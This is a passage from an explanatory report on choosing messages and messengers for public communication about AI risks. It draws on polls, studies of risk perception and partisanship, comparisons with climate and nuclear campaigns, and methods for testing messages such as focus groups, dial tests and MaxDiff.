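# Choosing Messages and Messengers for Public Communication about AI Risks

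## The choice of message and messenger

Public communication about AI risks includes the advertisements, open letters, speeches and campaign guides that companies, governments and campaigners use to try to change what ordinary people think about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Nearly all of it requires deciding what to say and who should say it. Suppose an advocacy group has money for one television advertisement and must choose between two scripts, one about office workers losing their jobs to software and one warning that AI could wipe out humanity. A computer scientist, the chief executive of an AI company and the pastor of a large church have offered to read whichever script the group picks.

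The jobs script seems safer than the extinction script because more people already share its concern. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% of Americans saw a high risk that AI will eliminate many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, as The Pulse of NH reported in *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But an advertisement that tells people what most of them already believe may not change much, and if the danger of extinction is real, they most need to hear about that. Among the possible speakers, the scientist knows the subject but is a stranger to most viewers. The executive knows what the company is building but makes money from it, so a warning could come across as a confession or a boast. The pastor has no expertise in AI, but some viewers who would ignore the other two might listen to him. He can also talk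 about families out of work from what he sees in his own congregation, but he has no such experience to draw on when talking about extinction.

A message is a specific text, script or video meant to change what people think or do about AI, and the messenger is the person or body that the audience sees as its source. The messenger may not be whoever paid for the message. Build American AI, a nonprofit that runs advertisements for the AI industry's legislative agenda, does not have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), so viewers see a patriotic name but cannot tell who funds it. The pastor is a trusted intermediary, someone who has no special authority on AI but passes a message on to an audience that already trusts them. A union, a family doctor or a local journalist could do the same. *From Catastrophic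 to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of trusted intermediaries to election research of the 1940s, which found that conversations with opinion leaders in their own communities influenced voters most.

Framing means presenting a subject through one aspect of it. For example, two groups have framed data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI systems run, in different ways that could both be true of the same building. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Build American AI announced a campaign, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, on the theme that the United States should build what it needs to lead the world in AI while protecting families and the environment. Center for Humane Technology's *AI and the 2026 U.S. Midterms*, a guide for election candidates, presents local families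 as bearing the costs, including higher energy bills, and having no say.

Messages about AI risk can focus on two broad kinds of danger. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Present harms are those people can already observe or soon expect, such as job loss, harm to children, bias and fraud. The labels are slightly imprecise, since mass unemployment from AI is still a forecast and some researchers expect catastrophe within a few years. The practical difference is that viewers can picture present harms in their own lives.

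Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues. It is separate from how worried they say they are when a pollster raises the subject. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, ranked AI 30th of 40 issues in importance to Americans in March 2026 and found it rising faster than any other. A politician can usually ignore an opinion on an issue that ranks this low, however many voters hold it.

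### Who chooses, and what they want

AI developers are politically divided. The president of OpenAI and the company's investors funded Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, gave $1 million to Public First, a network that set out to counter it and says it supports tighter regulation. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, put the two networks' combined spending on the 2026 primaries at $50.7 million, including $21.3 million on one New York congressional candidate.

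Advocates outside the companies split along similar lines. TechNet, a network of technology executives, says in *AI for America is a $25 million initiative* that its "AI for America" campaign aims to educate the public about how AI improves lives. Common Dreams reported in *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* that Guardrails Action, which wants strong regulation, and the polling group Data for Progress polled more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Guardrails Action then used the results as its message, warning candidates not to take the industry's donations.

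Regulators and other public officials need people to understand what a rule covers or how to protect themselves, and they gain little by frightening people who can do nothing about the danger. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how the public thinks about social issues, wrote *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) for policy leaders as well as advocates.

The people who commission messages want different things from an audience. They may want it to know more, to worry more, to support a particular law, or to do something, such as sign a petition or call a representative. Some want it to calm down. The evidence doesn't seem to fit well with a sequence in which a person who learns more worries more, then supports the law, then acts.

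Trippenbach and colleagues (two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public engagement with AI risk) asked 1,063 Americans to choose repeatedly among 18 messages according to which would most move them to act. Messages about jobs scored highest and messages about existential risk lowest. But in the researchers' focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs and rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A script about jobs could easily worry viewers and lead them to retrain without leading them to call their representatives.

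FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) illustrates a different conflict, between calming people and informing them. It recommends telling people that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data and that it has no human awareness. Participants in interviews and focus groups who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over seemed reassured when they read this. But FrameWorks also wants people to understand that biased data lead to biased decisions, and it concedes that the same wording might strengthen the belief that AI is objective, since a machine that only processes data appears free of human failings. It therefore recommends also explaining how people choose and prepare the data. A campaigner worried about extinction would object to the reassurance itself, because an AI system could be dangerous without being conscious.

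A message that works may work on only one measure. In March 2026, Harvard hosted a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superhuman AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports survey answers from 89 attendees before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, a large change for one event. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, because nearly everyone already agreed. The respondents had all chosen to attend. The questions covered their beliefs and priorities, so the survey cannot show whether any of them later took action.

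### From open letters to tested advertisements

Research on how to talk about AI predates ChatGPT. FrameWorks Institute (2021) studied how Americans understood predictive algorithms in policing, child welfare and health care. The debate over how to talk about AI catastrophe took its present form in spring 2023, with two open letters whose approaches were nearly opposite.

The first, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter combined several frames, asking whether society should automate away all jobs, let machines spread propaganda, develop nonhuman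 minds that might replace people, or risk losing control of civilisation. More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed by the time Kahn (2023) covered the letter in *Fortune* a week later. The institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May, but no pause followed.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, cut all of this down to one sentence on 30 May. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) carries the text, in which the signatories held that the world should treat lowering the chance of extinction through AI as "a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence contained nothing about jobs or propaganda, and no demand that any particular company or government do any particular thing. Its strength lay in the messengers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of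 the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, signed it alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. The scientist and the company chief had, in effect, agreed to read the same script. (Meta's leaders did not sign.)

The organisers stated fairly modest aims. They wrote in a preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), that they hoped to "open up discussion" and that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Vincent, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are". Trippenbach and colleagues later applied a harsher standard, whether the statement had mobilised the public, and found little sign that it had. Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came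 out but stayed very low overall, and searches for "AI regulation" remained near zero until August 2025, when the press covered a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The search data count against the expectation that a mass movement would follow, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the statement opened up discussion, which could happen among officials and journalists without anybody searching for the phrase.

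Systematic testing of messages grew around the time of these letters and afterward. FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) describes 50 short interviews in December 2022 and another 50 in August 2024, in which researchers tried out frames. The institute also ran survey experiments, in which people see different messages and researchers compare their answers, with 8,255 American adults in all. The Seismic test of 18 messages followed in October 2025. Academic researchers have since studied wording as well as theme. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants read briefing packets that either did or did not describe AI systems in human terms. The researchers used another packet, of "Doomsday" articles, to check whether one reading session could shift views at all.

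Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Democratic group Tomorrow Together commissioned polls in four competitive House districts, in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, and found that voters there objected more to attempts to block state AI regulation than to data centres. It built a $4 million advertising campaign on that finding, attacking the Republican incumbents for a 2025 vote on a bill that included a ten-year ban on such regulation, as Curi reported in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (2026). Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 federal and gubernatorial races with Democratic advertising about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The group argues that this is decisive, because campaigns test messages carefully before they spend and so many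 reached the same conclusion. The evidence is weaker than that, because Tech Oversight Project is itself a party to the fight and its count, made before the vote, shows what campaign staff expected to win. The advertisements also most often blamed technology companies for the cost of living or corruption in Washington, so a voter could see dozens of them without learning anything about the risks of AI.

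### Four strategies

The advertising group's problem has four competing answers. Seismic's researchers would lead with jobs or children, because they think people's existing concerns can build demand for rules that also guard against catastrophe. The people behind the 2023 extinction statement would name the worst outcome plainly, because they believe it could happen and that the public should know. TechNet and Build American AI would instead talk about benefits and national leadership. So would Taylor Budowich, a former White House aide whose $100 million campaign promotes the Trump administration's AI agenda and the race with China, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. FrameWorks would spend the thirty seconds explaining what AI is and where people make the decisions that shape it.

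How dangerous someone thinks AI is does not determine which message they prefer. Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously but advise against opening with it. The FrameWorks Institute thinks existential fear comes from a misconception and wants it kept in the background so that people can attend to bias and regulation. No experiment on messages will resolve that disagreement, because it is about what is true of AI.

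Other disagreements are about audiences. Evidence can help with these, though most of it comes from the United States and may not apply elsewhere. The strategies rest on different guesses about whether a frightening message moves people to act or makes them look away, and about whether viewers believe a scientist, a company chief or neither. The pastor may add nothing beyond a familiar face. The group with money for one advertisement would also want to know whether a script that does well in a survey goes on to change a vote or a law.

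## How public attitudes toward AI differ from attitudes toward other threats

Audiences see the dangers of AI differently from those of nuclear war and climate change in several ways. People who plan messages about AI often borrow from older campaigns about those two threats, which makes sense only where audiences see the dangers similarly.

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe made an early comparison in a survey of 2,000 Americans, which the research centre GovAI published in 2019. Each respondent considered a few risks from a list of 15, estimated how likely each was to occur in the next ten years, and rated its impact from 0 (minimal) to 4 (catastrophic). Harmful consequences of AI had a mean likelihood of 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest, and a mean impact of 2.29, the second lowest. Climate change had the lowest mean impact, 2.25, but a higher mean likelihood, 56%. The survey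 called it "failure to address climate change", so some low scores may have come from people who dislike climate policy. Respondents rated the spread of disease and a global recession as both more likely and worse than harm from AI.

Six years later, a different question produced a similar ranking. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 American citizens to pick up to three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction. The table shows their answers alongside the older ratings.

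| Threat | Likelihood, 2019 | Impact, 2019 | Picked as a likely cause of extinction, 2025 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war (2019: weapons of mass destruction) | 49% | 3.04 | 55% | 56% | 55% |
| Climate change | 56% | 2.25 | 34% | 56% | 12% |
| Pandemic (2019: infectious diseases) | 50% | 2.69 | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| AI | 45% | 2.29 | 16% | 12% | 18% |
| Global recession | 56% | 2.61 | not asked | | |

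In the last two columns, Republicans chose AI slightly more often than Democrats, possibly because respondents could choose only three items. Many Democrats had already chosen climate change or pandemics, which left them fewer choices for AI. YouGov avoided this problem in 2023 by asking about nine extinction risks separately. AI still came fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% at least somewhat concerned about each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). AI did worse in Britain when people had to think of it themselves. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked adults to name three likely causes of extinction without showing them a list, and an estimated 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change.

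By autumn 2026, a large share of Americans said in polls that AI might end humanity, but the size of that share depended on the question's wording. In a May and June poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said extinction from AI was likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% saw a high risk. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll the same month, 62% said AI could put humankind's future at risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.

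These results are compatible, because people can be concerned about a possibility without expecting it. A September poll for Politico, as reported in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), found a range of views with a single question. Of 2,064 adults, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A campaigner could accurately report 17%, 37% or 63%, depending on how many of these groups they included.

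People also worry about different kinds of harm. Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing so (33%). A script about machines escaping control therefore addresses the less common of the two fears, even though nearly three-quarters of the same sample said they were concerned about survival.

### Dread and the unknown

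The number of deaths a hazard is expected to cause is a poor guide to how much people fear it. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether the hazard can be controlled and how well science understands it. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), Slovic showed that most of the ratings could be reduced to two dimensions. "Dread" covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. "Unknown" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood by science and slow to show their effects. Nuclear power scored high on both, while nuclear war scored extremely high on dread but was more familiar because its effects were well known. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted it strictly regulated.

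AI seems to belong near nuclear power, at least when people think about its worst outcomes. Loss of control is part of the definition of dread. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about eight in ten Americans said in September 2026 that keeping AI under human control should be a high government priority. AI is also new, and 40% of YouGov's 2025 respondents said they understood the issues around it "not very much" or "not at all".

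But Slovic's method rated specific hazards, and "AI" isn't one. Medical X-rays and reactor accidents both involve radiation, yet people rated them very differently because they accept X-rays from a doctor and dread reactor accidents. They may see a chatbot that helps with homework and a system that escapes its developers just as differently. In the 2025 YouGov survey, 43% thought AI had been good for healthcare and medicine, while 58% thought it had been bad for job security. Someone who hears a warning about "AI" has to work out which kind or use of AI it refers to. Climate campaigners have less of this problem, because few people have pleasant everyday experiences that they associate with carbon dioxide.

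People who use AI more often tend to fear it less, though perhaps only because less fearful people are more willing to use it. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears asked specifically about AI for the first time in April 2026, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. AI damaging politics was the third most common fear, at 52%, behind corrupt officials (61%) and American involvement in a world war (58%). Among weekly AI users, 46% had this fear, compared with 55% of people who never used AI.

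### Why so much worry produces so little priority

Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In September 2026, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% named the advance of computers and technology, while 31% named an economic problem of some kind and 30% named the government or poor leadership.

AI is not unusual in being named by so few people. The same share, 1%, named the environment, pollution or climate change, despite decades of campaigning and far stronger partisan feeling, and less than half a percent named diseases. AI differs in that its importance to the public is rising. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* also ranked it low in importance, 29th of 39 issues, but found that it was rising fastest. An issue ranked that low has a lot of room to climb, and one year's rise doesn't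 show whether AI will reach the top ten.

Jain's poll shows that the same person can think extinction likely and still not treat AI as a top issue. Only 6% of voters listed AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list. This seems strange, because someone who really expected extinction would presumably rank it above everyday concerns such as petrol prices.

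Jain's own explanation is that the danger remains theoretical to people until they see effects in their own lives. As evidence, he notes that voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. He compares the issue to abortion. Polls had long found that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but it was hard to tell from them how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

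People are more likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs in general than to worry about losing their own. In the 2025 YouGov survey, 62% of Americans expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, but only 22% of employed people were worried about their current job. Most of the British public (57%) likewise expects widespread unemployment from AI, according to King's College London. Blue Rose found a smaller gap of the same kind in March 2026, when 77% were concerned about AI eliminating whole industries and 56% about themselves or a relative losing a job to AI within a year. In the same set of questions, 52% were concerned about such a job loss from any cause. Any cause includes AI, so this figure should have been at least as high as the 56% for AI alone. Mentioning AI seems to have increased people's concern.

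That oddity suggests another explanation, that many of these answers are shallow. A commenter in the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, about an earlier extinction poll, warned that people asked about an idea they have never considered give answers that are easily swayed and don't affect how they vote or whom they trust. This would explain why polls can find the same public 27% or 73% alarmed. It explains less well why AI kept ranking in about the same place, below nuclear war and climate change.

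How people label their concerns could also partly explain why AI ranks low as a priority. Blue Rose argues that voters experience AI and the cost of living as one threat, a rigged economy with a new tool. A laid-off worker who blames software might tell Gallup that the problem is the economy. Reuters and Ipsos found that 84% of Americans see AI as a threat to workers, compared with 60% for illegal immigration, yet in Gallup's September survey 10% named immigration as the top problem. Politicians have campaigned on immigration for decades, but few have campaigned on AI, so voters worried about AI have had few politicians to turn to.

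Everyone can see weather disasters, but people disagree about how to interpret them. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that only a fifth of Republicans and Republican leaners in a March 2026 Pew survey said climate change was harming people. By contrast, people so far rarely dispute that chatbots exist or that data centres are being built, although they may well disagree about whether AI caused the layoffs a company blames on it.

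### Trust in AI scientists and climate scientists

Climate campaigners could use scientists as their main messengers. The best evidence on whether AI campaigners can do the same comes from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025), which drew on surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The researchers used a national probability panel, whose members are recruited at random instead of volunteering. They asked about climate scientists in November 2023 (1,538 people), and about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716). Respondents rated 13 statements about credibility, prudence, bias, benefit and willingness to correct mistakes on a five-point scale, where higher scores are more favourable.

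AI scientists scored lower overall than both other groups in both years. In 2025, they scored slightly below climate scientists on competence (3.65 against 3.83). The gap was much wider on trustworthiness (2.97 against 3.62) and on sharing the respondent's values (2.67 against 3.31), and widest on unintended consequences (2.33 against 2.99). AI scientists scored very slightly higher on personal benefit to the respondent (3.34 against 3.29). People seem to consider AI scientists competent and their work useful, but not to trust them to foresee its effects.

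Views of AI scientists depend far less on politics than views of climate scientists do. Liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did. For AI scientists, the difference was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists and 2% for AI scientists in 2025. It also predicted who wanted federal money for climate research, but not who wanted it for AI research.

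A low score may mean different things in the two fields. People who distrust climate scientists usually doubt that the climate is in danger, while people who distrust AI scientists may do so because they think the danger is real and that these scientists are creating it. Walter and colleagues didn't separate researchers who build AI systems from those who warn about them, and their respondents may have pictured either. The finding suggests that an AI scientist reading the advertising group's script would start with less goodwill than a climate scientist would, though with about the same amount from each party. It doesn't show that warnings from AI scientists would fail. The fieldwork ended in February 2025, and public argument about AI has become much more political since then.

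### Whether AI is becoming a party issue

AI still divides Americans much less than climate change does. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64% said AI is developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). That 22-point gap is much smaller than the 56-point gap in the March climate survey, in which 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more. Pew has asked the climate question for a decade and has never found a gap below 51 points. Pandemics also became a partisan issue after COVID-19 arrived. Chicago Council data charted in the Lowy Institute's *Americans identification of critical threats* show that 87% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans called COVID-19 a critical threat. Partisans even disagree about the cost of living. In December 2025, 83% of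 Kamala Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters told Blue Rose that life had become less affordable in the past year.

Nuclear war is the real exception, with Democrats and Republicans one point apart in the 2025 table.

The trend is more worrying for anyone hoping to keep AI out of party politics, because liberals have become more concerned while conservatives have not. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a somewhat wider gap between the parties that month, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

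The conservative figure has hardly moved, but this is little reassurance, because a partisan gap can widen when only one side's views change, as happened with climate change. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs reports that the share of Republicans who see climate change as a critical threat has stayed about the same since it first asked in 2008, and was 21% in the survey it describes. The gap widened because the share of Democrats who see it that way rose to 77%. Attitudes toward AI have so far followed the same pattern, though the conservative figure for AI is much higher than the Republican figure for climate change.

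Partisan division also varies by question. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters wanted to pause development. AP-NORC found that similar shares of both parties gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation, but they differed on the environment and competition with other countries. This evidence suggests that the parties disagree more about what to do than about whether there is a danger. A message that only describes the danger can still reach both parties, while one that calls for a pause, or mentions China or data centre pollution, may sound partisan.

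#### How far party leaders could move opinion

An elite cue is a signal from a party or leader about which position followers should take. Such cues can strongly influence people's views. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave American students either a generous or a strict welfare proposal and told them which party backed it. Liberal students supported the strict version when they believed Democrats did, and conservatives supported the generous one when they believed Republicans did. The students generally thought they were judging the policy on its content.

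Politicians have begun to send cues about AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning the development of superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea, arguing that America should lead the race. Liberals may have become more concerned because of such cues, because a president they distrust is in charge of the technology, or because of the news. Trend data can't distinguish these explanations, but an experiment like Cohen's could, by randomly assigning people to see the same AI proposal with a Democratic sponsor, a Republican sponsor or none.

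A study from outside that partisan setting suggests what people think without the labels. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of proposals whose features varied at random, which let the researchers estimate how much each feature affected the choice. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either government or technology companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

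Proposals aimed at safety did 12 percentage points better than those aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety appeared in every country, though in China it was too small to be statistically significant. It held for AI in workplaces, policing and war. Americans also preferred government to company control, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. These choices varied with how risky and unpredictable people thought AI was and how much they expected it to affect them, but not with left-right ideology.

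Lundgren and Tallberg compare this to nuclear energy, where opinion on regulation has followed perceived risk and major events. The comparison is reasonable, but two features of the study limit what it can show about American polarisation. The analysis of ideology combined all seven countries, so a split in one country could disappear in the average. The study also presented the proposals without linking them to a party, whereas a bill in Congress will have party associations.

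Opinions about AI may not have hardened along party lines yet. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Only about half of each party's own supporters thought their party would handle it better. Voters who haven't decided which party handles an issue better have less reason to reject a message because of who sent it.

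### What carries over from climate and nuclear campaigns

The lesson about political parties applies most directly to AI. If climate is a guide, a cause can become partisan because one side grows more enthusiastic, even when the other side's concern doesn't fall. An AI campaign that recruits mainly liberal speakers may gain supporters this year but find it harder to pass a law later. For this reason alone, the pastor in the advertising group's dilemma has some value as a messenger, provided his listeners don't already associate him with a party.

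Climate campaigners also often told people that nearly all climate scientists agree, but this approach is poorly suited to AI. AI researchers disagree about extinction, the public trusts them less, and some of the best known run AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of those companies. Public opinion on climate change also shows that hopelessness can grow along with concern. In the March 2026 survey, 69% of Democrats and Democratic leaners, the group that most wants action, said countries would not do enough about climate change, up 18 points in four years.

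Nuclear power shows that a single event can affect public attitudes more than years of messages. Slovic's example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and enormous costs for the industry because people took it as a sign that experts did not have the technology under control. A train crash that kills many people has less effect because people understand trains. AI resembles the reactor more than the train in this respect, so an accident with few victims could change opinion quickly. Campaigners can decide in advance what they would ask for if one happened.

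*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, is a famous example of a frightening message, and people still dispute what it achieved. About 100 million Americans watched it when ABC broadcast it in November 1983. Conservatives had complained in advance that it would work as propaganda for the nuclear freeze, a campaign to stop both superpowers from building more nuclear weapons. In *Before and After The Day After* (1986), William Adams and colleagues compared opinion before and after the broadcast and found little change in views on arms policy; most viewers had already known that nuclear war would be terrible.

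The film's defenders point to Ronald Reagan, who saw it a month early and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of missiles. But he had disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983, the Soviet leadership had changed by the time he signed, and he concluded in the same diary entry that America needed a deterrent as well as peace. The film may have affected him without being the reason for the treaty.

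Viewers of an AI version of *The Day After* would understand the threat less well than the original audience did. Americans in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and knew who owned the missiles, so the film had little to teach them. Far fewer people today could describe how an AI system might cause a catastrophe. That leaves a film more room to change minds, but it would first have to persuade viewers that the story could happen. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press about its September poll, could easily picture self-driving trucks taking his work on Interstate 35. For the larger danger he referred to *The Terminator*, and said he didn't know where it would land and had no way to control it.

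## How messages and messengers are tested

The advertising group could skip testing and ask experienced campaigners which script will work. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested how good such advice is. They collected 172 short texts that campaigners had used to argue for or against 21 policies, such as legalising marijuana, and measured how far each one moved opinion in a large survey experiment. They then had 1,524 people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups, and 21,247 members of the public, predict the results.

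Political professionals and the public both did barely better than chance at predicting which messages persuade. The public overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for that, the professionals' predictions were not meaningfully better. Long experience and expertise on the issue didn't help either. The professionals were the right people to ask, since 91% of them said they were directly involved in developing messages, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). The experiment collected at most about 390 answers per message on average, so its measurements were noisy, and even a perfect forecaster would have seemed to make some mistakes.

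The results of a smaller study, *Politicizing mask-wearing*, were more favourable to professionals. Academics and behavioural science practitioners predicted the effects of messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, although every group overestimated them. The study covered only seven messages on one topic, so it is weak evidence for trusting a consultant's judgement about AI.

General rules of persuasion don't help much in choosing a message. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face, such as whether to tell a story, whether to stress gains or losses, and whether to mention the other side's case. On average, these choices made little difference to how persuasive a message was. Teams therefore need to test their actual scripts, and a careful team starts with cheap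 methods to produce candidates, then uses expensive methods to compare them.

### Interviews and focus groups

Open-ended interviews show which words people use for a subject before a campaign supplies any. The researcher recruits a few dozen people from the intended audience, asks broad questions before narrow ones, records the answers and sorts them by theme. In a focus group, a moderator puts similar questions to perhaps eight people at once, who also react to each other. The result is a list of phrases, worries and misunderstandings. Ron Theusch's reference to *The Terminator* is a typical item, because a scriptwriter can use it to anticipate what many viewers may picture when they hear about dangerous AI.

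In March and April 2026, the polling firm Slingshot Strategies had a national sample of 1,087 American adults answer questions about AI aloud into a microphone, then transcribed and categorised their answers. The firm's *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) put 33% of them in a "concerned but mixed" group. A few said, without prompting, that even the people building AI don't seem to be in control of it. One woman in Michigan, quoted in the firm's *FOCUS POLL* (2026), thought mass unemployment would sink the whole economy because robots don't buy consumer goods, an argument a copywriter might not have thought of.

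A common error is to treat a prompted answer as a spontaneous one. Slingshot says its method lets it hear what people think without leading them. Its opening question, which asked how people broadly felt about AI, fits that description, but some later questions don't. Before asking about jobs, the firm told respondents that an AI executive had said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. It then reported that 48% expressed fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. Those respondents had just heard a frightening message from a particular messenger, and there was no comparison group that hadn't heard it.

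The firm's questions about war have a similar problem. Respondents leaned against military AI when the question described Anthropic's refusal to let its technology be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. More supported it than opposed it when the question described the American military using AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran faster than would otherwise be possible. Slingshot says the responses changed because the second question was more specific. But each question also presented only one side's case, so it's unclear from the answers which difference caused the change.

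Another weakness of focus groups is that one confident speaker can sway the rest, and people often say what seems acceptable in front of others. If six of eight participants dislike the extinction script, the team learns some reasons for disliking it but still cannot tell what share of the public would agree.

### Dial tests

Researchers use dial tests to find weak passages in a draft video. Participants watch it while adjusting a dial or an on-screen slider, which usually runs from 0 to 100 and starts at 50. They turn it up when they like or believe what they hear and down when they don't. Software records each participant's setting every second and shows the average as a line across the video, often with separate lines for Democrats and Republicans. A moderator then replays the passages where the line peaked or dipped and asks participants why they reacted that way. The research firm Engagious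 has used such tests on messages about AI.

Suppose the line stays at 62 until the scientist says "recursive self-improvement", then falls to 48. The team could replace or explain the phrase, but it should first check the timing, because people take a few seconds to react and may have been reacting to the previous sentence.

The bigger risk is editing a script until nobody dislikes any of it. A dial records momentary approval, and viewers may turn it down at a grim line even if that line persuades them more than the rest of the script. This matters a lot for the extinction script, because a viewer who thinks "that's nonsense" and a viewer who thinks "that's horrible, and it might be true" may both turn the dial down. The moderator can help distinguish these reactions by asking about them in the discussion afterwards.

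### MaxDiff

Researchers use maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, to rank a longer list of candidates. People find it hard to put 18 messages in order, and if they rate each one separately they tend to give high marks to nearly everything. In a MaxDiff question, respondents instead pick the best and worst of a few items. Sawtooth Software, which sells a program for the method, describes a typical exercise as eight to fifteen questions, each showing four or five items from a list of about 15 to 40. Every item, and every pair of items, appears about equally often.

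The simplest score is

(times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown.

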